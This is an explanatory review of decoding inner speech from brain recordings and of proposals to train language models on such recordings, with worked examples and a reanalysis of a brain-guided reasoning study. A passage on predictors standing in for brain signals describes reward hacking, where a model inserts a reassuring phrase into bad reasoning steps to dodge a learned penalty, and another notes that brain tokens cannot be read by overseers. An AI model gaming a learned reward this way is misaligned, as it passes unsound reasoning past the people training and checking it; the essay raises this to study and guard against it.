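Adding the recordings halves the language model's error rate, and mismatched recordings make it worse, so the recordings clearly matter. But the model's prompt also explained that a patient was communicating, and with a generic prompt the error rate rose from 37% to 55%. Nobody could write such a precise hint about what the malaria researcher will think next, and she is unlikely to think every word five times.

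*The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding heard words, notes that word error rates for speech decoded without surgery have only recently become significantly better than chance. Decoding typed sentences gives better results. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues used MEG to record nine people for ten hours each while they typed. Their decoder, the second version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty, got 39% of words wrong on average. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that the first version got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 68% with EEG. The EEG result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to record experts with a portable cap.

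The competition's organisers treat typing as a separate problem because typing decoders don't currently help patients who can't move their fingers. These decoders also add little to AI training, since the keyboard has already recorded the text.

### Silent speech on request

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with implants, including T15. They compared brain activity as participants tried to say seven words, imagined saying them, heard them or read them. Each word produced a similar pattern in all these conditions, though usually a weaker one when the participant wasn't trying to speak. Because the patterns were similar, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could recognise some inner speech.

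In one participant, T12, a simple decoder identified the right word 98% of the time when she tried to speak and 73% when she imagined speaking. Guessing at random would have been right 14% of the time. Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences that the team showed them. The word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only two of them tried, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

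The malaria researcher would need an implant, and at those rates the transcript of her ten-word thought about the pilot and the drug target would contain two or three wrong words at best and more than five at worst.

Results without surgery are much weaker. For *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) made 12,000 MEG recordings of one man as he imagined saying a digit. A small neural network named the right digit 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the digit was on the screen while he imagined saying it, so some of the accuracy may come from seeing or reading it. The network relied most on activity about a quarter of a second after the digit appeared, which Kwon and colleagues link to recognising a word. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that any study of inner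 speech has to separate the brain's response to the cue from the inner speech itself.

*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) analysed MEG recordings of 13 trained musicians as they listened to or imagined two short poems. The decoder picked the right word 14.2% of the time for heard poems and 7.1% for imagined ones. A version trained on shuffled pairings of recordings and words got about 4% in both cases. Everyone had the same two poems, and the decoder was given the start and end of each word, so this was a far easier task than decoding an unknown train of thought.

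### When nobody asks for silent speech

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. T12 memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. People often remember such a sequence by repeating words such as "up, right, up" to themselves. A decoder using signals from one of her speech areas could identify the arrow in each position better than chance. It couldn't do so when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she drew the same movements from a picture made of lines. The signal was also stronger when she memorised the arrows as words than as an image. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

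In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. An ordinary language model would tend to put the decoded numbers in ascending order, because people usually write them that way, so the team used one limited to number words, with no information about their order. The decoded numbers still rose as the participants counted, but didn't rise when the team ran the same analysis on silent sentences.

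The last test comes closest to recording the malaria researcher. The team asked participants either to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when they were thinking, but most of its sentences were gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues didn't publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether they represented what the participants had thought. They say they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking.

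Decoders for thoughts without words are also limited to simple cases. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (*Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, 2026) trained decoders on brain scans of six people who looked at pictures and read captions, then tested the decoders on scenes the same people imagined. An imagined scene is much more concrete than a suspicion that a pilot result is too good to be true.

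| What the person did | Device and people | Possible answers | Result | Chance or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard words | MEG, 1 | 50 words | 9.5% right | 2% right |
| Heard stories | fMRI, 3 | Any words | More than 90% of words wrong, but often the right gist | Slightly more words wrong |
| Tried to say sentences from a screen | Implant, 1 | 125,000 words | 0.8% of words wrong | Nearly all wrong |
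| Silently said sentences from a screen | Implant, 3 | 50 words | 14–33% of words wrong | About 98% wrong |
| Silently said sentences from a screen | Implant, 2 | 125,000 words | 26–54% of words wrong | Nearly all wrong |
| Imagined saying digits | MEG, 1 | 10 digits | 22.6% right | 10% right |
| Imagined poems | MEG, 13 | Words in two poems | 7.1% right | 3.9% right |
| Counted shapes, with no instruction to use words | Implant, 2 | Number words | Decoded numbers rose | No rise |
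| Thought about a topic | Implant | Any words | Mostly gibberish | No right answer to compare with |

The chance figures for sentences assume that a decoder picks words at random, but a language model would do better than that even without a recording. The rows aren't directly comparable because, as Yang and colleagues note, picking a word from a list, transcribing a sentence and reconstructing its meaning are different tasks, although all of them produce text.

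### Using a decoder on someone new

Developers would save a lot of recording time if a decoder trained on volunteers' data worked on the malaria researcher straight away. In the table, only the imagined-poem result came from people whose data the decoder had never seen, and they imagined the same two poems as everyone else. Each implant user had a decoder trained on their own brain activity. For silent sentences, Kunz and colleagues used up to an hour of the participant's inner speech, plus earlier recordings of the same person trying to speak.

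Tang and colleagues' fMRI decoders did substantially worse when trained on other people's brain responses. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) reduced this problem by aligning a new person's brain responses with those of people already recorded. The new person still needs time in the scanner, but much less than 16 hours.

*Subject-Independent Imagined Speech Detection via Cross-Subject Generalization and Calibration* (Ko and Kim, 2025) adapted an EEG decoder to new people using only 10% of each person's data and reached 78% accuracy. But the decoder detects imagined speech without identifying the words, so it might show only that the malaria researcher was talking to herself.

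Adding other people's recordings can still help. *Text Without Typing* reports that Brain2Qwerty's median word error rate was 66.5% when it was trained on one person's recordings and 47.8% when it was trained on those of all nine. Banville and colleagues, by contrast, gained little from adding people when decoding pictures. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which had 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people, more data per person again helped more than extra people did.

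### How much of the transcript is a guess?

A sentence can get a high score because it fits the brain activity or because people often say things like it. Suppose the malaria researcher silently says, "The pilot result looks lucky." The decoder gets the first four words right and has two candidates for the last one. The brain activity fits "lucky" three times as well as "good". But the language model gives "good" a 30% chance of coming next and "lucky" only 1%. If λ is 1, the decoder multiplies how well each word fits the brain activity by the probability the language model gives it.

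| | "good" | "lucky" |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fit with the brain activity | 1 | 3 |
| Language model's probability | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Probability if these are the only two options | 91% | 9% |

The decoder outputs "The pilot result looks good", which turns her doubt into approval, and gives "good" a probability of 91%. It would choose "lucky" only if the recording favoured that word by more than 30 to 1. Halving the language model's weight (λ), as Jayalath and Parker Jones did, reduces the probability of "good" to 65%, but the decoder still chooses the wrong word. It chooses "lucky" only if λ is below about 0.32.

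A stronger signal would solve this problem. If the brain activity favoured "lucky" by 100 to 1, the decoder would get it right even with the language model at full weight. But silent speech gives a weaker signal than attempted or heard speech, so decoders must rely more on the language model. Maghsoudi and colleagues varied this weight and found that the best setting gave the language model more influence for imagined poems than for heard ones. When they used only one source to rank a shortlist of words, the brain data did better than the language model for heard poems but worse for imagined ones.

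Falling error rates can be misleading. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the improvement on a leading benchmark for implants came from language modelling rather than from extracting more of the brain signal. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, warns that language models can pull the output towards probable text and away from what the user meant.

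Two studies by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, both from August 2026, measured this. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) describes the first, which reanalysed 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made with a P300 speller, a device that flashes letters on a screen and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. The team combined the brain signals with 25 language models and measured how much each kind of evidence shifted the final probabilities. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the shift and the brain signal for the rest. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right character when the brain signal alone would have led to the wrong one.

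That is reassuring for spelling, where users deliberately attend to one letter and the device can repeat the flashes, but it is little evidence about silent reasoning. For the malaria researcher's sentence, the language model supplies roughly three-quarters of the evidence, measured by the logarithms of the two ratios (3 and 30).

The second study simulated noisier input by adding typing errors to messages and asking 20 language models to repair them (Yesil Science, *AI changes the meaning of brain signals*, 2026). The models changed the meaning in 2.2% of cases when the text had no errors and in 60.3% when 40% of the characters were wrong. Once 20% to 30% of the characters were wrong, the models introduced fluent mistakes more often than they fixed errors. Of the repairs that a model rated at least 90% certain, 28.4% didn't match the original message.

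For comparison, *Text Without Typing* reports that the part of Brain2Qwerty that reads the brain signal got about 25% of characters wrong after training on 90 hours of data. The comparison is loose because Meta fine-tunes its language model for the task, while the simulation used models to clean up text.

A good guess by the decoder helps T15, because he sees the sentence and can correct it. But the guesses make the data circular when developers use the transcript to train another language model. The new model gains little from a correct guess, since a language model could already predict that word, and a wrong guess trains it on a thought that nobody had.

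The most valuable words in a trace are ones like "lucky", to which a language model assigns a low probability, and decoders are worst at these words. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* reports that, in leading systems, words with less than a 10% chance of appearing in their sentence have three times the error rate of more predictable ones.

These mistakes wouldn't average out over many recordings, because they would push every expert's trace towards what a language model would predict. A developer might then conclude from 667 decisions that experts reason much like language models.

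As a precaution, developers can use a weaker language model, as Kunz and colleagues did for counting, and accept rougher text. They can also decode the same recording with two language models that expect different words, and keep the words they agree on. A third option is to save the brain evidence for each word next to the transcript. In the malaria researcher's case, this would show that the recording favoured "lucky" by three to one, even though the transcript reads "good". But if the signal is too weak to favour any word, most of the text will be a guess whatever the developer does.

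### Checking a thought that nobody else can see

To calculate a decoder's error rate, researchers need to know the correct words. Card and colleagues chose the sentences T15 tried to say in their tests, but at home he chooses his own, so they rely on his ratings. If a decoder produces "the pilot looks wrong" while the malaria researcher sits in silence, developers have nothing to compare it with. They therefore have to train the decoder on speech with known words and hope that free thought produces similar brain activity.

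She could rate each sentence as T15 does, but T15 is judging a sentence he deliberately composed a moment earlier. A half-formed doubt is harder to remember, and a fluent transcript might convince her that she had thought something she hadn't.

Tasks with predictable steps provide a partial check on the decoder. In the earlier question, to find that 27% of villagers who test positive have malaria, she might work out that 1.8% of villagers are infected and test positive, that another 4.9% are healthy and test positive, and that the total is 6.7%. If the decoder produced 1.8, 4.9 and 6.7 in that order while she worked in silence, the match would be unlikely to be chance, provided that the decoder's language model hadn't been exposed to the question.

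Unfortunately, developers need brain recordings least for tasks with known steps, because those tasks usually have a verifier too. They would have to assume that a decoder that works on sums also works on choosing between projects.

Another option is to ask people afterwards what they were thinking. Tang and colleagues had participants imagine telling five one-minute stories in the scanner and then tell them aloud outside it. The team matched the decoder's output to the right spoken story every time, compared with a one-in-five chance by guessing. However, the participants had prepared the stories, and a decoder's output can match the right story even if many of its sentences are wrong. People's later reports of spontaneous thinking are also less reliable than a retold story.

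Developers can test a trace without the person's own report by using it to predict her behaviour. Suppose a trace shows that the malaria researcher rejected the field study because of the rainy season. Developers could then offer her the expensive field study in a dry region described earlier, which she should refuse if her real objection was cost.

A language model could guess many of the experts' follow-up choices from the evidence about the projects alone, so a fair test would measure whether adding the traces improves its predictions. If the traces raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 200 decisions, so the 667 short decisions would be enough.

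A successful prediction would support the main reason in a trace, but not every step leading to it. The researcher may consider an option for a few seconds and drop it, so her later choices can't confirm that she thought of it. Those discarded options are a large part of what a recording is supposed to capture that her finished paper leaves out.

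## Turning brain recordings into a training signal

The decoder mistakenly turned the malaria researcher's "lucky" into "good" because it had to produce a fluent sentence. Developers can instead train a model directly on the recording, or on a single number extracted from it. Researchers have proposed five main ways to do this.

| Design | What people do while a BCI records them | What the recording becomes | What the finished system runs |
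|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tuning | Listen, read or watch | Numbers for the model to predict | The model alone |
| Reinforcement learning from human brain | Rate a model's answers | Part of the reward | The model alone |
| Chain of thought from human brain | Follow a model's reasoning step by step | A penalty on doubtful steps | The model alone |
| Brain tokens | Solve problems | A hidden sequence before the answer | The model, which generates its own brain tokens |
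| Distillation | Make decisions | An extra input for a teacher model | A student model that never sees brain data |

### Predicting brain activity as a second task

Brain-tuning starts with a model that already works. Its general form adds a second loss, or measure of error, to the usual one:

L = L(task) + λ L(brain)

L(task) is the error on the model's ordinary task, such as predicting the next word. L(brain) is the error in predicting a person's brain activity from the model's internal activity when both receive the same words, sounds or pictures. The weight λ sets how much the brain data count.

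Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) named the method in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* and used no task loss. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The speech model receives a 16-second clip, and an added layer turns the model's average output into a prediction for each of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that the scanner measures. Training adjusts the added layer and most of the model to reduce the squared difference between predicted and measured activity. After training, the model no longer needs the added layer and takes in sound as it did before.

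Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained text models with both a language loss and a brain loss. One of their two datasets contains about 40 minutes of fMRI from each of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They multiplied the language loss by 0.1 and the brain loss by 10. The two losses are on different scales. The brain loss is the negative of a correlation, so it stays between −1 and 1, while a language loss can easily be 3.

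They also trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words about equally well. A model can therefore learn to predict text without representing it as a brain does, so the brain loss adds a constraint that ordinary training lacks. This result doesn't show whether the constraint helps the model do anything else.

Collecting the recordings takes far more effort than training a model on them. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) used about 28 hours of fMRI training data from each of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. At $935 an hour, the scanner time alone would cost about $26,000 a person. Training a model on one person's data took about 70 hours on a single graphics processor. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) instead maps several people's responses into a common format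 and trains one model on all of them, which should reduce the influence of any one person's quirks.

The most obvious risk is that the model gets better at predicting brain activity but worse at its main task, as happened to the image classifiers in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026). A developer can reduce λ, the weight on brain prediction, but Mineault and colleagues warn that a weighted sum of goals is inflexible in practice and that one goal often dominates the rest.

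### Adding a brain signal to the reward

Donoso proposes recording people while they do a job that developers already pay them for, which is rating a model's answers. The method, called reinforcement learning from human brain, trains the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

- θ stands for the model's adjustable values.
- x is a request and y is the model's answer. E means the average over many requests and answers.
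- r(x, y) is the score from a reward model trained on people's stated preferences.
- B(x, y) is a single number taken from brain activity that reflects how much a person values the answer. Donoso suggests areas such as the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. The weight α sets how much this number counts.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it. The logarithm is positive when the answer has become more likely, and β sets the cost of moving away from the earlier copy.

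Without the B term, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The formula has an exact solution, which shows how much the extra term can matter:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( (r + αB) / β ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two research plans get the same reward, the earlier model was equally likely to write either one, and the brain signal is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a fully trained model would write the first plan 2.7 times as often as the second.

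Donoso expects adding EEG to rating sessions to increase their cost only slightly. fMRI would cost more and be less comfortable, but it can measure activity in deep structures such as the ventral striatum. An eye tracker could show which words the rater was reading at each moment, so developers could link a burst of surprise to a particular sentence. Developers could also train the reward model to predict both ratings and brain signals, instead of adding a separate term.

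However, the brain signal may add no new information. If it is proportional to the rating, so that B = c × r, then r + αB equals (1 + αc) × r. The developer could get the same result by multiplying the rating by a constant, without recording anyone.

If the signal differs from the rating, it may differ for bad reasons. The malaria researcher might enjoy a plan that praises her earlier work on drug targets more than one that criticises it. Donoso suggests recording several brain regions at once to account for novelty, effort and the person's internal state. That might remove some distortions, but developers would need to know which ones to look for.

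### Penalising a doubtful step

Donoso's other method, chain of thought from human brain, scores one step of reasoning at a time:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, h, z) − β log( π(z | x, h) / π₀(z | x, h) ) − γB(x, h, z) ]

Here x is the problem, h is the reasoning so far, and z is a possible next step. The reward model r learns from people's choices between possible steps. The β term again limits how far the model can move from its earlier copy. B is now a signal that the step is unreliable, recorded from frontal brain areas involved in controlling behaviour and weighing alternatives. The formula subtracts B, weighted by γ, so a strong signal counts against the step.

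B measures a person's reaction to a step the model wrote and doesn't record the person's own reasoning, so this is process supervision by brain signal. If the step makes the malaria researcher think of the rainy season, the formula keeps only a number indicating that the step seemed unreliable and leaves out the better step she thought of.

Suppose the model has two possible next steps. Step A is "The pilot worked, so fund the drug target." Step B is "The pilot was small, so check it before relying on it." Raters slightly prefer A, perhaps because it is more decisive, but it produces a much stronger signal of doubt. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the scores are:

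| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Logarithm of the probability ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Brain penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score without the brain penalty | 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 |
| Score with the brain penalty | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73 |

The brain term switches the preference from step A to step B, and would do so for any γ above about 0.21. If the earlier model wrote both steps equally often, a fully trained model would write A 7.4 times as often as B without the brain term, and B 7.4 times as often as A with it.

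Reactions are also much quicker to collect than decisions. If the researcher spends 20 seconds on each step, she can react to 270 steps in the 90 minutes she would need for one short decision. Donoso argues that even fMRI is fast enough to record reactions to steps, because a reasoning step is much longer than a word. Scoring individual words would probably require EEG or MEG.

Donoso suggests that the signal could also guide how a model explores a problem. If most possible next steps get a heavy penalty, the model could go back and try a different route. If a line of reasoning looks neither reliable nor hopeless, the model could investigate the doubtful point separately before going on. For the malaria decision, it might check how many patients were in the pilot. The finished model has no access to the brain signal, so it would have to learn these habits during training or include a program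 that estimates the signal.

A greater difficulty is that hard steps may look like bad ones, because activity in frontal areas also rises with effort. A correct but unfamiliar statistical argument might get a large penalty, while a familiar-looking mistake gets none. The model would then learn to write reasoning that is easy to follow. Experimenters could test for this by showing people right and wrong steps that are equally hard, but they would have to use problems with known answers.

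### When a predictor stands in for the brain

Training produces far more text than people can read. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 requests, as Yin and colleagues did, and the model writes eight answers to each. At one minute per answer, reading them all would take people 667 hours, while Yin and colleagues' whole training run took about three hours. People couldn't read the answers in advance either, because the model's answers change as it learns.

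Donoso therefore allows B, the brain signal, to be measured or predicted. A predictor works like a reward model, except that it learns from recordings and estimates the brain signal instead of a rating.

The model can then learn to exploit the predictor. Suppose people in the recordings showed little doubt when they read steps containing the phrase "although the sample was small", because those steps happened to be careful. The predictor may learn to associate the phrase itself with a low penalty. The model can then add the phrase to a bad step and avoid the penalty, even though the malaria researcher would doubt the step just as much.

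The exact solution lets us calculate how large this effect could be. Suppose all the steps the model might write next have the same reward and should get a penalty of 0.9. One in 1,000 contains the phrase, and the predictor wrongly gives those steps a penalty of 0. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 90, so it appears in 8% of steps. If the developer doubles γ to give the brain signal more influence, the phrase appears in 89% of steps. Raising β would reduce this effect, but the model would also learn less from correct predictions.

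Mineault and colleagues call this behaviour "reward hacking", meaning that a system gets a high score without doing the real task. The reason to expect it here comes from other learned rewards, such as the rubric judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, not from experiments with brain signals. Training on a measured signal carries a milder version of the risk, because a model could learn to write wrong arguments that really do reassure people. If the reward comes from a predictor of that signal, the model can also score well with text that would reassure nobody.

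Donoso considers the related problem of overfitting, in which a predictor learns the peculiarities of a few people or one type of scanner. Donoso's suggested remedies include recording more people, combining EEG with fMRI, and starting from existing models that predict brain responses, though Donoso notes that those models' training data may not cover the signals involved in valuing or reasoning. With better data, the predictor would make fewer mistakes, but training would still reward the model for finding those that remain.

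Developers can at least check for exploitation by recording people's reactions to the model's newest steps. At 20 seconds a step, one person can react to 180 steps in an hour. If the predicted penalty keeps falling during training but the penalty measured from these recordings doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the predictor, and the developer should stop training the model and retrain the predictor on the new recordings.

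### Thinking in brain tokens

Mineault and colleagues suggest putting hidden brain tokens between the question and the answer, where many models now write a chain of thought. To make the tokens, a program cuts a recording into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list of patterns. If the list has 1,024 patterns, each piece becomes a number from 1 to 1,024, and a model can learn to predict the next number much as it predicts the next word.

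With x as the problem, b as the brain tokens and y as the answer, the model learns two things together:

p(b, y | x) = p(b | x) × p(y | x, b)

During training, the brain tokens b come from a person working on the problem. After training, the model generates its own brain tokens and then writes an answer based on them.

Csaky proposes a more flexible version in which the model also decides when to think. Before each token, it chooses a type k, such as a private brain token or a word of the answer:

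p(next token | past) = Σₖ p(k | past) × p(next token | k, past)

The model could write half a sentence about the pilot, switch to brain tokens, and then finish the sentence. Csaky reasons that a model needs a way to deliberate before acting, but doesn't have to deliberate in words. That fits the evidence from people with aphasia.

Ideally, each training example would contain a problem, a recording of someone's brain activity while solving it, and that person's answer. Because such recordings are scarce, Csaky suggests starting with recordings of people listening to speech. For other training examples, a model would predict the brain tokens that the target answer would evoke, and developers would insert these in place of real ones to give the model practice with the format. But because the predicted tokens come from the finished answer, they can't reveal options the person considered and dropped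 before writing it.

Even with real recordings, the model may learn to produce brain tokens that resemble real ones but carry no information about the problem. *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction for MEG* (2026) warns that generated recordings can match simple statistics of real ones without depending on the prompt. A model might produce the typical rhythms of a person thinking hard, whatever the question. Developers could test for this by swapping in brain tokens from an unrelated problem. If the answers are just as good, the model isn't using the content of its brain tokens.

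Small errors can also build up, because the model trains on real brain tokens but later has to continue from those it generates. Csaky proposes gradually replacing the real tokens with generated ones during training, so that the model learns to continue despite its own mistakes. People also can't read brain tokens to look for signs of trouble, as they can with an ordinary chain of thought. That is awkward for Mineault and colleagues, who aim to make AI safer.

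Mineault and colleagues also mention programs that search through a tree of options, as Go programs do. Developers could train such a program to visit each option about as often as a person's brain activity suggests she considered it. This could preserve the options the malaria researcher discarded without her having to put them into words, if a decoder could identify which option she had in mind.

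### Learning from a teacher that sees the recording

In distillation, one model learns to copy another model's outputs. Csaky would train a teacher that sees both the problem and the brain recording, then train a student that sees only the problem. The student's adjustable values, φ, should minimise:

E[ KL( p(a | x, z) ‖ π(a | x) ) ]

Here x is the problem, z is the brain recording and a is a possible action, such as choosing the diagnostic test. The teacher gives each action probability p, and the student gives it probability π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of p × log(p / π) over all the actions. It is zero when the teacher and student give every action the same probability, and very large when the student gives a probability near zero to an action that has a high probability under the teacher.

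The recording serves as privileged information, much as biopsy results can help trainee doctors learn to read X-rays.

If the malaria researcher's recording shows that she nearly chose the field study, the teacher might give the diagnostic test a probability of 50%, the field study 40% and the drug target 10%. A student trained on these probabilities would learn that the field study was a close second, while one trained on her paper would learn only that she chose the diagnostic test.

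But the student can't learn to respond to a recording it isn't given. Suppose experts facing a certain kind of problem choose the diagnostic test half the time. In half the recordings they seem to lean towards the test, and the teacher gives it an 80% probability. In the other half, the teacher gives it 20%. The student gets the same kind of problem each time, so the best it can do is predict the average, 50%. With enough data, a student trained only on the experts' decisions would reach 50% too.

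The student needs less data when it trains on the teacher's estimates. A bare decision counts as 1 or 0, which gives a variance of 0.25 around the average. The teacher's estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09, so the student can reach the same precision with 36% as many examples. A developer with 667 short decisions would get the precision of about 1,850 bare decisions.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the teacher's probabilities are right. The teacher has to learn them from the same 667 recordings, each containing a huge number of measurements. It could easily learn a chance correlation between, say, blinking and choosing the field study, and pass the error on to the student.

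Csaky also proposes distillation between sensors. One model would learn to identify slowly changing mental states from fMRI, and a second would learn to estimate the same states from EEG or MEG. If these faster signals contain enough information about those states, developers could collect later recordings without an fMRI scanner.

### Starting with simpler reasoning

Donoso would get recordings of people reasoning by following the progression in *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models*, from narrow experiments to open-ended ones. The results could eventually become part of the demonstrations people write for fine-tuning.

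In simple experiments, a mathematical model can estimate what a person ought to be thinking. For example, in a hypothetical card game, following a rule wins 80% of the time while the rule is in force and 20% of the time after it has secretly changed. The player starts 95% sure that the rule still holds. If she updates her belief correctly and ignores the chance of further changes, her confidence falls to 83% after one loss, 54% after two and 23% after three. Experimenters can look for a brain signal that follows those numbers.

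Donoso, Collins and Koechlin found signals of this kind in an experiment published in 2014. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected the confirmation of a new rule, and part of the prefrontal cortex was involved when people went back to an old one. The malaria researcher did something similar when she lost faith in the drug target and looked for an alternative. In *Human brain data* (2026), Donoso adds that developers could run early tests on existing recordings from research on emotion and decision-making before paying for new ones.

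A curriculum for choosing research projects might begin with the card game, then let players pay for extra information before they choose, then move on to the 90-minute folder of evidence and finally a real decision. Mathematics can guide only the earlier stages. Nobody can calculate how much confidence a malaria researcher should have in her pilot result after reading the folder, so developers would have to assume that the signal from the card game still means the same thing there.

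The experimenters could partly test this assumption by checking whether the signal predicts a change of mind. If the signal shows her confidence in the drug target falling, she should be more likely to abandon that target in the next few minutes. This test works for open-ended problems as well as card games because the experimenters can see what she chooses. If the prediction holds, it would show that the signal reflects her doubts, but not that her doubts are justified.

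For problems too long for one session, Donoso suggests splitting the reasoning into shorter tasks, with one level of reasoning dividing up the problem and another solving the parts. Donoso concedes that lessons from short tasks may not carry over to long ones. For example, the malaria researcher's most useful thought was to remember the rainy season. An experimenter who gives her the short task "Could the rainy season ruin the field study?" has already supplied the thought the developer wanted to record.

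## What experiments with brain-trained models have shown

Experiments are at least possible with short reasoning tasks, because researchers can scan several people solving the same problems and then give those problems to a model. The closest test of the proposal so far is *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), which used fMRI recordings of people making simple deductions to change how language models answer questions of the same kind.

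### Steering a model with recordings of deduction

The team used scans of ten adults judging 70 problems, taken from a public dataset. Each problem had three premises and a conclusion. About half the problems sorted things into groups (if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink), and the rest ranked people by speed, height or age. The invented words stop people and models from relying on general knowledge. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether the conclusion followed, usually within one to three seconds, and got 86% right. The ten models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable values, got between 71% and 97% right before any training on brain data.

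To turn a scan into a change in a model, Xiao and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They gave the model a problem and recorded its internal activity, x, in the middle layers.
2. They fitted a formula, ŷ = Wx + b, that predicts one person's brain response from the model's activity. The prediction ŷ has one number for each voxel, in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to deduction. Each person, layer and type of problem got a separate formula.
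3. They picked a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right, and calculated which change to x would make Wx more similar to the person's measured response, y.
4. They moved x a little in that direction and repeated the calculation.

If similarity is measured by squared difference, the direction in step 3 is Wᵀ(y − Wx). Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, both equal to 1, and the scanner measures one voxel. If W is (2, 1), the predicted response is 3. If the measured response is 5, the prediction is 2 too low, and the direction is 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). Adding a tenth of this to the internal numbers changes them to 1.4 and 1.2 and raises the prediction to 4. The first number changes more because it has more influence on the prediction.

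The team mostly used a different measure of similarity, which worked slightly better. They also left out b, the constant that corrects for the average difference between the model's activity and the scans. Leaving it out improved the results, but it means the model isn't simply becoming more like a brain. After fine-tuning, the models' activity did not consistently predict the scans any better by the usual measure.

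In six models that made mistakes on both types of problem, steering turned every wrong answer into a right one. The test was lenient, because there were only two possible answers, and the team checked the model's answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was correct. A problem also counted as solved if any of the ten people's scans worked. One person's scans alone fixed between 52% and 86% of the mistakes. When the team used a similar procedure on problems that the models already had right, up to 38% of the answers became wrong. The procedure depends on knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it to steer a model towards the best malaria project.

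A fairer test was to average the successful directions and apply the result to new problems without checking the answers along the way. That helped four of the six models.

### How large was the gain?

The most useful comparison is between two fine-tuned copies of each model. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy on the correct answers to the 70 problems and the other on the same answers plus the brain recordings, which they used only for problems that the model got wrong and at least one person got right. They then tested both copies on new problems with different invented words and with the premises in every possible order.

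| Test | Gain from adding brain data |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same types, average of ten models | 2.2 percentage points |
| Same test, range across models | 0.5 to 6.4 points |
| "If–then" and "either–or" problems, Mistral 7B, best of five runs | 13.2 points (from 70.5% to 83.7%) |

The gain of "up to 13%" reported in the abstract is for one model on one kind of problem. That figure compares the best of five runs with the best of five others, so luck may account for some of it. Still, nobody in the dataset had solved "if–then" problems in the scanner, so the model had learned something that carried over to a new kind of deduction. The typical gain was 2.2 points, or about one extra correct answer in every 45 problems.

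When the team replaced the brain scans with random numbers, the models still did better than models trained on answers alone, but real scans produced a significantly larger gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra training procedure, which draws on patterns in the model's own activity, and only the rest can come from the brain scans.

Random numbers are also a weak control because they lack the structure of real scans, in which neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. A stricter control would shuffle the real scans across problems, so that the model trains on problem 12 with somebody's response to problem 40. If shuffled scans worked just as well, the gain would not depend on how people solved each problem. Xiao and colleagues' controls for fine-tuning used random numbers and the correct answers in place of the scans, so they do not rule this out.

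Another possible explanation is that the scans revealed the correct answers. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the scanned brain areas included part of the precentral gyrus on both sides, which contains the motor cortex. Because the training used only scans from people who had answered correctly, any trace of the button press would also indicate the correct answer. However, when the team replaced the scans with the correct answers, the models did no better than with random numbers, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the experiment without the motor areas would be a more direct test.

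Mistral 7B still benefited from brain data when the team added up to 192 computer-generated problems with answers to its training data, although they ran this test only once. They found only small changes in the models' general abilities after training. But in Llama 2 7B, training on answers alone raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 36.8% to 41.1%, while training on both answers and brain data raised it to only 37.4%.

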